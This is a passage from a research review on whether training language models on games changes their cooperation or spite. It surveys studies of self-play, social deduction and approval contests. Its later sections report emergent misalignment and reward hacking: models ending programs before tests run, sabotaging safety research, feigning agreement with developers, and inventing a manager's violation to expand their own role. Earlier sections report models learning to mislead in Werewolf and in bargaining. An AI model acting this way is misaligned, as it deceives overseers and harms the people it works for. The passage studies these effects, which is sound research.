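Part of the improvement in Hanabi probably comes from learning to keep replies short, which has little to do with cooperation. Overlong replies lose games, and a badly formatted reply ends the game and loses all the points. The tic-tac-toe specialist lost 9.6% of its Mini Hanabi games through overlong replies. A version trained on tic-tac-toe without a length penalty lost 20.4% that way and averaged only 38.18. Both players were copies of the same model, so the scores don't measure how well it would cooperate with a different model.

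In a separate experiment, however, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker together, and it scored 24.48 on Mini Hanabi, below the untrained model. The low score seems to reflect how well the training worked rather than damage to cooperation from more zero-sum training. The model also did poorly at Leduc hold'em, an unfamiliar zero-sum poker game, scoring 30.0 compared with 43.0 for the tic-tac-toe specialist and 63.0 for the poker specialist. Another model, trained on all three games with SPIRAL's learning rule, scored only 24.93 on Mini Hanabi, even though its training included Hanabi.

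MARSHAL's training, unlike SPIRAL's, also penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point, which may have limited any change in its disposition.

### Collapse against a fixed opponent

Yuan and colleagues also trained specialists against fixed expert programs. The poker specialist trained this way still played Kuhn poker well. But it scored zero on Mini Hanabi, a game in which two players share every point, as if it were working against its partner.

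The model's other results suggest that it had not learned to want to harm others. It lost every test game of tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, which helped its opponents and hurt only itself. An agent that wanted to harm others would have tried to win. More likely, the model had stopped giving usable answers in any game except poker. It kept most of its general ability, scoring 86.2% on one set of maths problems, compared with 87.6% before self-play training.

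The tic-tac-toe specialist trained against a fixed opponent scored 34.93 on Mini Hanabi, slightly higher than the untrained model but far below the 50.48 scored by the version trained through self-play.

Liu and colleagues found something similar with SPIRAL. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 34.0% on the reasoning tests before training, 43.4% after self-play on Kuhn poker, 33.4% after training against a fixed Gemini model, and 29.6% after training against a fixed Mistral model. The game was zero-sum in every case, so the payoffs can't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the opponent, because the model can learn to exploit a fixed opponent's weaknesses, whereas a copy of the model keeps improving.

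### Games of hidden loyalties

Social deduction games such as Werewolf and Avalon involve a lot of persuasion, unlike tic-tac-toe and poker. Players receive secret roles on two sides, and the smaller side usually tries to mislead the larger one during a public discussion before the group votes. The two sides have opposed interests, but players on the same side win or lose together.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on these games. Rewarding only the final result worked poorly. In Werewolf, the average reward climbed to about 0.88 out of 1 and then fell to 0.38. A win depends on many statements and votes by many players, so it gives little indication of which ones helped.

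Rewards for particular skills worked better. One model trained to identify players' loyalties from records of Avalon games improved its accuracy from about 55% to 78%. In another experiment, each of five models played a secret ally of the werewolf. It picked a player who wasn't the werewolf and earned reward when the others voted against that player. All five models improved at this, by 2 to 29 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also trained a single model to play everyone on one side, and its win rate in six-player Werewolf rose from about 25% to nearly 100%.

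These models learned to turn a group against someone for a reason they knew was false. This ability could clearly do damage outside the games. But the rules of the game require it, and the published results only cover behaviour within the games, so they don't show whether a trained model would shift blame onto a colleague in ordinary work. The reward also doesn't favour spite over self-interest, because players share all their gains with teammates and can only gain from opponents what those opponents lose.

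### The missing measurements

All these studies measure how well a model does a task, either alone or with others that have the same goal. In AutoGen, a correct answer benefits every agent, so no agent has to choose between its own gain and another's.

Skill at competitive games can't substitute for the missing measurements of cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models and finds that they play competitive games in increasingly similar ways but differ widely in how much they cooperate. In ten games that tested cooperation, Anthropic's leading models often cooperated at high rates, while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash almost never did.

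No published study appears to have tested whether a language model trained on zero-sum games would give up some of its own payoff to harm a stranger, or compared such a model's choices in a social dilemma with those of a similar model trained on something else. Piche and colleagues measured cooperation in social dilemmas, but they also trained their models on those dilemmas.

The experiment would require no new training, because Yuan and colleagues have released their trained models. Anyone could offer the untrained model and the three specialists the chance to give up one point to destroy three of a stranger's. During training on tic-tac-toe and poker, the model was told in its prompts that it was competing and should win, while for Hanabi it was told to aim for the highest score. A model may have learned to compete only when told to, so researchers should run the test both with and without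 such an instruction.

*You Only Align Once* (2026) reports a similar test of models fine-tuned to cooperate. Its second environment is a simulation called Sugarscape, in which agents compete for resources and trade in pairs. A hundred trained agents and a hundred untrained ones received the same prompt urging them to exploit others. The trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades, and the untrained ones 21.6%. So fine-tuning can give a model a way of treating others that persists in a new setting, even under pressure to behave differently, which makes it more plausible that competitive training could do the same. But those agents were trained directly to cooperate, whereas two-player zero-sum games don't reward spite as such.

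## Fine-tuning language models on game payoffs and testing them on other games

The agents in Sugarscape had learned to cooperate from examples of cooperative talk. A game's payoffs give a model much less guidance, because it receives only a score.

If a model trained on one game's payoffs then behaves differently in a second game, any of several changes could explain it. Suppose a model learns to defect in the prisoner's dilemma and then defects in an unfamiliar game. Its values may have changed, for instance because it now cares less about the other player. It may instead have learned a habit tied to the prompt, such as picking the second of two options. Or it may have aimed for points all along and only now learned to work out from a payoff table which choice earns more.

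### Greed without a zero-sum game

Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on three social dilemmas, rewarding each agent for its own points. The games were a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players divide hats, books and balls without talking, and a new game called Trust-and-Split.

In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both state simultaneously how many coins they want. If their requests total more than ten, the coins are divided in proportion to the requests. The table lists the payoff of the player with the winning hand first.

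| | Losing hand asks for 0 | Losing hand asks for 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Winning hand asks for 10** | 100, 0 | 50, 5 |

Over many rounds, each player holds the winning hand about half the time. Two players who ask for coins only when they hold it average 50 points a round, while two who always ask for everything average 27.5.

Agents trained to maximize their own points ended up at 27.5. They truthfully told each other their hands but still asked for all ten coins. In the game with hats, books and balls, they made the highest possible bid for every item, including those the other player valued more. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started above the greedy level and fell to that level.

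This greed could come from either selfishness or spite. When a player asks for ten coins with the losing hand, it gains 5 points and the other player loses 50. In a single round, an agent that values an outcome at u − kv, where u is its own payoff and v is the other player's, asks for ten whenever k is above −0.1. A selfish agent (k = 0) and a spiteful one (k > 0) therefore act alike. The result does rule out an agent that values the other player's points at more than a tenth of its own. The training also contained no zero-sum game.

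The agents also learned to mislead. When Piche's team trained a Qwen model against a frozen copy of OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-120B, the Qwen model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS, running with low reasoning effort, accepted the argument.

Rewarding agents for the sum of both players' points made them cooperate. They averaged 49.9 when paired with each other, but only 17.5 when paired with greedy agents, which got 50.6. Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment to train agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit.

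Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its advantage, which is how much better the agent did than expected. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, the partner's advantage multiplied by the sum of the agent's own past advantages, with recent rounds weighted more heavily. The coefficient β scales this term. The next table gives an invented example with β = 1 and all past rounds weighted equally.

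| Agent's action | Agent's advantage | Partner's advantage | Signal if past advantages sum to +2 | Signal if they sum to −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help at a cost | −1 | +3 | +5 | −7 |
| Harm at a cost | −1 | −3 | −7 | +5 |

Training strengthens actions that help the partner if the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt the partner if the agent has been doing badly. The agent learns to return favours and to punish, which gives its partner a reason to cooperate.

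The trained Qwen agents averaged 41.6 with their own copies in Trust-and-Split, and 26.2 against greedy agents, which got 30.0. In the game with hats, books and balls, they reached about 86% of the maximum joint score. When the researchers removed the extra term, every run produced greedy agents. A new agent trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate because exploiting its opponent didn't improve its score.

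The method failed in two of the eight runs, where the agents still ended up greedy. An Olmo model trained the same way stopped producing usable answers in all three of its runs. The agents also took advantage of partners who always cooperated, earning 134 points to their partners' 103 in the game with hats, books and balls.

The bottom right cell of the table is relevant to spite because training there rewards an agent for lowering its own payoff by 1 to lower its partner's by 3. The agent does this harm to get better treatment, but it could come to value punishment for its own sake. Piche and colleagues tested their agents with new partners in the games the agents had trained on. It is still unknown whether the greed or the punishment would appear in a different game.

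Sometimes a network fails to compromise more because of its training partner than because of its reward. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on Deal or No Deal, the bargaining game that Liao and colleagues also used. The standard method first trains a network to imitate people, then improves one copy by having it bargain with another that stays fixed. Nearly 80% of the human conversations ended in a deal, so the fixed copy had learned to agree to almost anything. In one conversation it accepted a deal worth nothing to it. The learner so had no reason to compromise, and when two such learners met, each kept repeating its demands.

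People were less obliging, and failed to reach a deal with the standard agent in 19.8% of about 100 conversations. They failed in about 5% of conversations with an agent whose reward fell by 0.75 points for every point of difference between the players' scores. People also earned more with the fairer agent, 5.7 points compared with 4.7. The agents' own scores didn't differ significantly, because the standard agent got better deals but fewer of them.

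The best of the six agents was nevertheless selfish. It had trained with an uncompromising partner and learned that negotiations could end without a deal. It had the same reward as the standard agent, so self-interest alone can't explain why the standard agent refused to compromise.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to other matrix games

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested transfer more directly. It fine-tuned the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 4 and the other player got nothing. In the main experiments, the opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move.

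Different copies of the model learned from different rewards.

| Reward | What the model earned in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own points |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting if the other player had just cooperated, otherwise 0 |
| Combined | Its own points, minus 3 for the same betrayal |

The prompt used "action1" for cooperation and "action2" for defection, and included an instruction to answer without explaining the reasoning. The selfish model learned to defect, the utilitarian model learned to cooperate, and the deontological model almost entirely stopped betraying cooperators. Models whose reward was switched from selfish to moral halfway through training unlearned some of their selfishness.

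Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on the prisoner's dilemma and four other games, against an opponent that moved at random. They renamed the actions "action3" and "action4". In every game, the deontological model almost never defected against an opponent that had just cooperated. The researchers take this as evidence that moral strategies can generalise.

One of the new games, Defective Coordination, casts doubt on this. In it, both players do best by choosing the action that used to mean defection.

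| | Opponent: action3 | Opponent: action4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: action3** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Model: action4** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

Against a random opponent, action4 earns the model an average of 2 points and the pair an average of 4, while action3 earns them 0.5 and 1. Action4 is therefore the better choice for maximizing either the model's own payoff or the total. The utilitarian model, whose reward in training had been the total payoff, almost always picked action3. It had apparently learned to choose whichever action took the place of "cooperate".

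Tennant and colleagues ran other checks that support the same conclusion. In one, they kept the original action names but swapped their meanings. In another, they reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table.

| Model and test | Choice if it had learned its goal | Choice if it had learned a name or position | What it chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, Defective Coordination | Action4 | Action3 | Action3, almost always |
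| Selfish, meanings swapped | Defect | Cooperate | Mostly cooperated |
| Selfish, table reversed | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperated about as often as it had defected before |

With the meanings swapped, the selfish model looked very moral and the moral models looked worse. In training, the models had learned a habit tied to the prompt's wording and layout, and they kept to it even when the payoffs warranted a different choice.

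Tennant and colleagues also tried prompts with no payoffs. When a prompt mentioned only a game and the other player's last move, the selfish model responded to action3 with action4 more often than chance would predict. They suggest that selfishness learned in one setting may carry over to others, but acknowledge that the model could just be following the order of the numbers. In a more everyday version, action3 meant cleaning the house with a flatmate and action4 meant waiting for the flatmate to do it alone. Choices became closer to random, although the selfish model still leaned towards leaving the work to the flatmate. Of these results, this one suggests most strongly that the model learned a value, but the cooperative option again had the lower number.

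In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) criticise the study on similar grounds, arguing that its training and test games are too alike, and its training too long, to show that anything general was learned. They trained a Qwen model with four billion parameters on written moral dilemmas and tested it on dilemmas it hadn't seen. Training on utilitarian choices raised the model's agreement with such choices by 0.757 on a scale from 0 to 1, and training on deontological choices raised its agreement with those by 0.450.

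These dilemmas are much more varied than payoff tables, and the model had to write out its reasoning, but the test has a weakness related to the one An and Du criticise. The first of the two actions was the deontological choice in 75% of the evaluation set, so a model that habitually picked the first action would score well on deontological choices. The habit would help much less with the utilitarian choices, where the first action was right in about 59% of cases.

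*Pedagogical Games* provides better evidence of a transferable value. A model trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. A preference for one action name is unlikely to explain that result. But the improvement appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, in which each player decides whether to contribute to a pool that benefits everyone. Training on two-player reciprocity games had no such effect, and the difficulty of the training games also had to suit the model's ability. If this pattern is general, the game Tennant and colleagues chose is poorly suited to teaching a value that transfers.

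### Better calculation

A model can also change how it plays without training against another player. In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on economics problems. They first trained it to imitate 868 worked solutions from a larger model, then used reinforcement learning on 1,800 problems to reward correct, properly formatted answers. They called the resulting model Recon.

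The researchers had each version play ten games against a copy of itself, 20 times per game, and counted how often the pair reached a Nash equilibrium. They also measured win rates against GPT-4o-mini in ten other tasks.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics problems answered correctly | 48.3% | 59.7% | 63.0% |
| Equilibrium reached, all ten games | 59% | 63% | 69% |
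| Equilibrium reached, prisoner's dilemma | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium reached, stag hunt | 50% | 45% | 60% |
| Win rate against GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 53% | 56% |

The natural explanation is that the model got better at calculation, because it was rewarded for correct answers. The training problems included questions about equilibria, so the model was applying a skill from training when it played. Equilibrium play rose by about ten percentage points overall, which is roughly two standard errors. The changes in single games are too small to interpret. For example, the increase from 95% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma is one game out of 20.

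When two copies of the model play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both to defect, so a more cooperative pair would have scored lower on this measure. Zhou and colleagues count the rise in score as a gain in economic rationality, but someone who recorded only the defections could as easily have reported that studying economics made the model less cooperative.

Training on competitive games also improves play at other competitive games, as one would expect if the model were gaining skill. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning on three social games raised a model's win rate on three unfamiliar ones from 38.6% to 54.4% in the main run. That run was lucky, since ten runs averaged 45.8%, and one rerun reached 51.4% before falling back to 38.1% with further training.

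Training on a series of games can also make later play worse. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) trained agents on increasingly complex games, and the agents' payoffs in a repeated public goods game with punishment fell by 27.4%. The lower payoffs could mean that the agents contributed less or that they punished more, a distinction that matters for a study of spite.

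### Teaching a utility function

Researchers can test whether a model has learned a value by training two copies in the same way on different values and comparing them. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They solved simple economic games for two kinds of player, a rational one that maximises its own payoff and a moral one that also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it did. They then fine-tuned a separate copy on each player's choices and reasoning.

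The original GPT-4o cooperated far more than people do. In a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, it cooperated 97% of the time as first mover and returned cooperation 98% of the time as second mover, compared with 30% and 31% for people. The payoffs made little difference. In one version, returning cooperation meant giving up 45 points so that the other player would gain 35, and GPT-4o still did it 90% of the time. The simple formula can produce that choice only if k is below about −1.3, and an agent with such a k would rather lose a zero-sum game than win it. A strong dislike of being ahead could also explain the choice, but Lu and colleagues suspect that the model follows a fixed rule of cooperating when it can.

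They tested the fine-tuned copies on two very different tasks. In the first, the copies answered questions about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives. Both copies approved of them. The rational copy was less willing to buy one when its own family would be riding in it, while the moral copy gave the same answer whoever the passengers were.

In the second task, two sellers repeatedly set prices. The competitive level in the table is the Nash equilibrium price.

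| Model | Prices when the prompt hinted at collusion | Prices when the prompt stressed competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Close to a monopolist's | Slightly above the competitive level |
| Rational copy | Moderately above the competitive level | At the competitive level |
| Moral copy | Lowest of the three, but above the competitive level | Well below the competitive level |

These tests are harder than Tennant's to pass by repeating trained responses, because setting a price or choosing a car looks nothing like picking an action in a small game. The two copies also serve as controls for each other, since they received the same kind of training but were taught different preferences.

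However, the moral copy doesn't seem to have learned exactly the value its trainers specified. Under its utility function, a seller considers what would happen if its rival charged the same price, and such a seller would do best near the monopoly price. Taken literally, the function therefore favours higher prices, but the moral copy charged the lowest. It may have learned a looser idea of decency that includes the customers. That would be a change in values, but its trainers couldn't have predicted it from the utility function.

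Lu and colleagues also tested two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, without fine-tuning them. Both acted much like the rational player, almost never cooperating except when they accepted offers in the ultimatum game. So general training in reasoning can produce self-interested play without training on games that reward it.

### From the Red-Black game to Sugarscape

The Sugarscape agents in *You Only Align Once* also learned by imitation. Their training game, Red-Black, is a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. The members of each team argue and then vote to cooperate or defect. Both teams gain 3 if both cooperate and lose 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Some rounds multiply these payoffs, and the last round multiplies them by ten.

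The researchers had a larger model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games. They kept the dialogues in which it cooperated and argued for everyone's welfare, and dropped those in which it reasoned about retaliation or only about results. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to imitate the remaining dialogues, with no reward for winning points.

Placing one trained model among four untrained teammates raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2% in versions of the game with stories the model hadn't seen. When the trained model could vote but not argue, the rate was 38%, so most of the effect came from its ability to persuade.

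In Sugarscape, the trained agents completed far more of their trades, as described earlier, and also lived longer. Of the trained agents, 85% died of old age rather than starvation, compared with 13% of the untrained agents. Sugarscape has no vote between red and black, so a habit of choosing one label can't explain these results.

Better calculation might explain the improvement in trading. Each agent needs both sugar and spice and burns through one of them faster, so agents that don't trade tend to starve, and even a purely selfish agent that understood its situation would trade. Once two agents have agreed on a trade, each can still cheat by not handing over the goods, so the rate of cheating would be more informative than the number of completed trades. That rate would still need careful interpretation, because the agents remember their partners and might stay honest to protect future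 trades. A third population, fine-tuned on an equal amount of dialogue about something else, would help to show how much of the improvement came from better negotiating.

### What the model was like before

All these comparisons depend on the model's starting point, which ordinary training can change a lot. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three stages of seven open model families: the base model, trained only to predict text; a version fine-tuned on demonstrations; and a final version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds, seeing either the last two rounds or the last 40.

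Showing the models more history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point for the base versions, 8 for the fine-tuned versions and 11 for the final ones. With 40 rounds visible, models from the later training stages also cooperated less overall. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in five of the games, at the payoffs most favourable to cooperation.

| Game | Base | After demonstrations | Final |
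|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared pool | 59.8 | 43.2 | 42.2 |
| Limiting use of a shared resource | 68.0 | 31.4 | 23.6 |
| Paying to benefit two others | 54.3 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| Volunteering for a task that needs one person | 80.6 | 51.9 | 46.0 |
| Joining a project that needs enough members | 87.2 | 80.8 | 85.2 |

The traveller's dilemma was an exception to this pattern. Players in that game gain by undercutting each other's claims, but the later versions made higher, more cooperative claims than the base models.

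Ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations can by itself reduce a model's cooperation rate by about 40 percentage points. If a team started with a base model, as SPIRAL did for its largest gains, trained it on zero-sum games and found a drop of that size, the drop alone would not show that zero-sum training caused it. The comparison model therefore has to start from the same checkpoint.

Cooperation can also fall without the model's attitude to others getting worse. When the choice was whether to pay to benefit two others, base models cooperated 53 to 54% of the time at every payoff setting, which is close to chance. In the shared-pool game, halving the return on contributions lowered cooperation by about 3 percentage points for the base models and about 10 for the later versions. Fine-tuning may have made the models more responsive to payoffs, and in a social dilemma each player's own payoff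 favours defecting, at least in the current round.

In *CoopEval* (2026), every modern model tested defected throughout in ordinary social dilemmas, mostly citing self-interest. Zero-sum training could not lower these models' cooperation further, even if it made them more spiteful. How much models cooperate before game training also varies between companies, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* attributes those differences to how each company trains its models. Comparing one company's game-trained model with another's ordinary one would therefore reveal little about the effect of training on games.

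### Telling a new value from better calculation

Habits tied to the prompt are the easiest explanation to rule out. Researchers can shuffle the names and positions of the actions throughout training, let the model reason before it answers, and include test games in which the usual choice is a mistake. Given Tennant's results, these precautions are essential, at least for small models that answer without reasoning.

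Distinguishing values from calculation is harder, and the evidence so far favours calculation when the training reward is only a score or a correct answer. The best signs of a transferred value come from *Pedagogical Games* and from Lu's two copies of GPT-4o, where the trainers rewarded or demonstrated the value itself, which two-player zero-sum payoffs don't do for spite.

If zero-sum training changes how much a model cooperates, the most likely reason may therefore be that the model has become more skilled. A model that used to cooperate by rule, as GPT-4o seems to, could learn to compare payoffs and start defecting in the prisoner's dilemma without becoming hostile. A test that lets the model give up some of its own payoff to reduce a stranger's would help distinguish skill from hostility, because better calculation makes a selfish model less likely to take that option.

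| Change in the model | Cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma | Giving up 1 point to destroy 3 of a stranger's |
|---|---|---|
| Better calculation by a selfish model | Falls | Stays rare or becomes rarer |
| Enough spite | Falls | Becomes common |

Lu and colleagues also used a method that could turn such choices into a measurement. They estimated how much a player dislikes being behind, α, and how much it dislikes being ahead, β. Leaving out their separate term for moral reasoning, a player with u points whose partner has v values the outcome at

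u − α max(0, v − u) − β max(0, u − v).

The estimates for GPT-4o were 0.04 for α and 0.61 for β, compared with 0.16 and 0.24 for people, so its choices showed a much stronger aversion to being ahead than to being behind. A spiteful player would enjoy being ahead, which makes β negative. If α is a positive number m and β is −m, the formula becomes (1 + m)u − mv, which is the same preference as a k of m/(1 + m). Estimating α and β before and after zero-sum training would show whether a model had moved toward this preference.

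Researchers would also need to check that their test can detect spite, which they could do with a model trained to be spiteful. Chawla and colleagues list a suitable reward, though they didn't train an agent on it. It sets α to 0 and β to −1, so the agent earns its own points plus any lead over its partner. Suppose such an agent and a stranger each have 10 points, and the agent can give up 1 to destroy 3 of the stranger's. This trade would leave them with 9 and 7, giving the agent a reward of 11 instead of the 10 it gets from leaving the stranger alone. If a model trained on this reward in one game refused the trade in another, a refusal by a model trained on zero-sum games would be weak evidence that it isn't spiteful.

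## Competition for approval and wider changes from narrow training

Companies mostly compete for other people's approval, as when a customer chooses between two products. Political candidates do the same when a voter chooses between them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models for contests like these and found that as the models won more approval, their messages usually became more deceptive or inflammatory.

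### Training on what an audience prefers

El and Zou had a model write a sales pitch for an electronics product, a campaign statement for a political candidate, or a social media post about a news article. They prompted it to stay faithful to its source. For each source, the model wrote two messages, reasoning before each, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The simulations were based on short character sketches, one of which described Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

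El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the message that most people preferred, along with the reasoning behind it, and discards the other message. Text feedback trains on the preferred message in the same way, but also trains the model to predict what each person thought of both messages. They applied both methods to 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models, then tested the models on new products, candidates and articles.

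The trained models beat their untrained versions in 50.1% to 57.5% of simulated choices, where 50% is a tie. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%).

GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of problem. The table gives the percentage of messages with each one.

| Problem | Qwen: before | Qwen: rejection | Qwen: text feedback | Llama: before | Llama: rejection | Llama: text feedback |
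|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Unsupported figures in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Unsupported figures in posts | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

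Problems became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons, but most started out rare. For example, Qwen's misrepresentation rose 57% after rejection fine-tuning, from nine pitches in 1,024 to about 15. El and Zou call the unsupported figures disinformation, though the check tested only whether a message contained numbers missing from its source. One post put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article gave it as at least 78.

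The paper's best-known figures also need care because they pair results from different runs. Its abstract sets a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first number comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning and the second from Llama trained with text feedback. In the run with the 6.3% gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in harmful content.

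El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and misrepresentation again rose, by 19% and 18% on average. Unsupported figures in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%.

### Whether competition was the cause

All these checks used messages from the tasks the models had trained on, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether a model that learned to embellish sales pitches would also mislead people elsewhere.

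El and Zou's experiment also can't show that competition caused the embellishment. The "rival" in training was a second draft by the same model, and they didn't train a model without a rival for comparison. A company with no competitors could use the same procedure to learn which of two drafts its customers preferred. A useful control would be to have the simulated customers rate each pitch alone, then train the model on the highest-rated pitches. If misrepresentation rose as much, the cause would be optimising for approval. El and Zou suggest that real audiences might reduce the problem, since people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications.

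The harm in these tasks also falls on the audience instead of the rival. The contest between the writers is constant-sum because only one of two pitches makes the sale. But a customer who buys a phone case because of a false claim about its material loses too, and a writer that cares only about winning has reason to make that claim. Neither writer can give up anything to hurt the other, so the experiment doesn't test for spite.

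Models can also deceive each other in competitive settings without special training. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between models that ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. The instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception. The researchers classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high after the sender had received one, and 1.58 times as high when the sender was short of stock. But the category also includes proposals to fix prices, which would help the rival at the customers' expense. The study compared competing and solitary agents only on profit, so it doesn't show whether the agents would have been more honest without competitors.

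Competition doesn't always reward bad conduct, either. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models competed for karma, the points that posts earn on Reddit. The paper reports that the three models that picked harmful content least often took the top three places, and that nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful picks. The models picked harmful content about equally often whether they were ahead or behind.

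### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct can make it behave badly in unrelated settings, an effect they called emergent misalignment. A model trained to deceive customers might therefore also behave badly outside sales.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe the original experiment. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws that the user hadn't requested or been warned about. When asked questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to 48 preregistered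 questions.

The experiment had two control models. One was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure code as the misaligned model, but the users in its training data asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither control became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early avoided it in most cases. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about why it happens. One explanation is that a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning can shift it towards a bad one. An experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this. Blocking a small set of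 patterns in a model's internal activity during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding the same patterns to a model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

### Reward hacking

In the insecure-code experiment the model copied examples. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by ending a program before any of its tests can run. It is closer to training on games because the model learns from a score.

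In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with such flaws. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), once the models had learned to cheat, they reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models learned to cheat fairly reliably, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. When the prompt described the possible cheats, the worst runs averaged 4 to 6% across six tests of misalignment. When the models had also trained on documents about the cheats, one run reached 15%.

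Much of the increase in the runs with documents came from a single test. In it, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand the model's role if one more human manager breaks the rules. The model can then invent a violation, which one small model did in up to 71% of trials. Inventing a violation is serious misconduct, but it isn't evidence of spite because it benefits the model.

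Jose and Stastny ran their own version with a larger Llama model. They gave it 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so honest solutions failed. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while models trained on corrected versions of the problems didn't.

### Reversal and self-description

More fine-tuning can undo much of the damage. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' answers were, how often the models chose harmful options in hypothetical situations, and how harmful the models rated themselves. The scores run from 0 to 1 and were close to 0 before any of this training.

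| Training data | Measure | After bad examples | After good examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Harmful answers | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia | Harmful intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Trivia | Self-rating | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | Harmful answers | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code | Harmful intentions | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Code | Self-rating | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, self-ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with actual harmfulness, so asking a game-trained model to describe itself would be an easy first check. But the trivia models' answers improved much less than their stated intentions, so a reassuring self-description isn't enough. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which counted only the most harmful of ten answers to each question.

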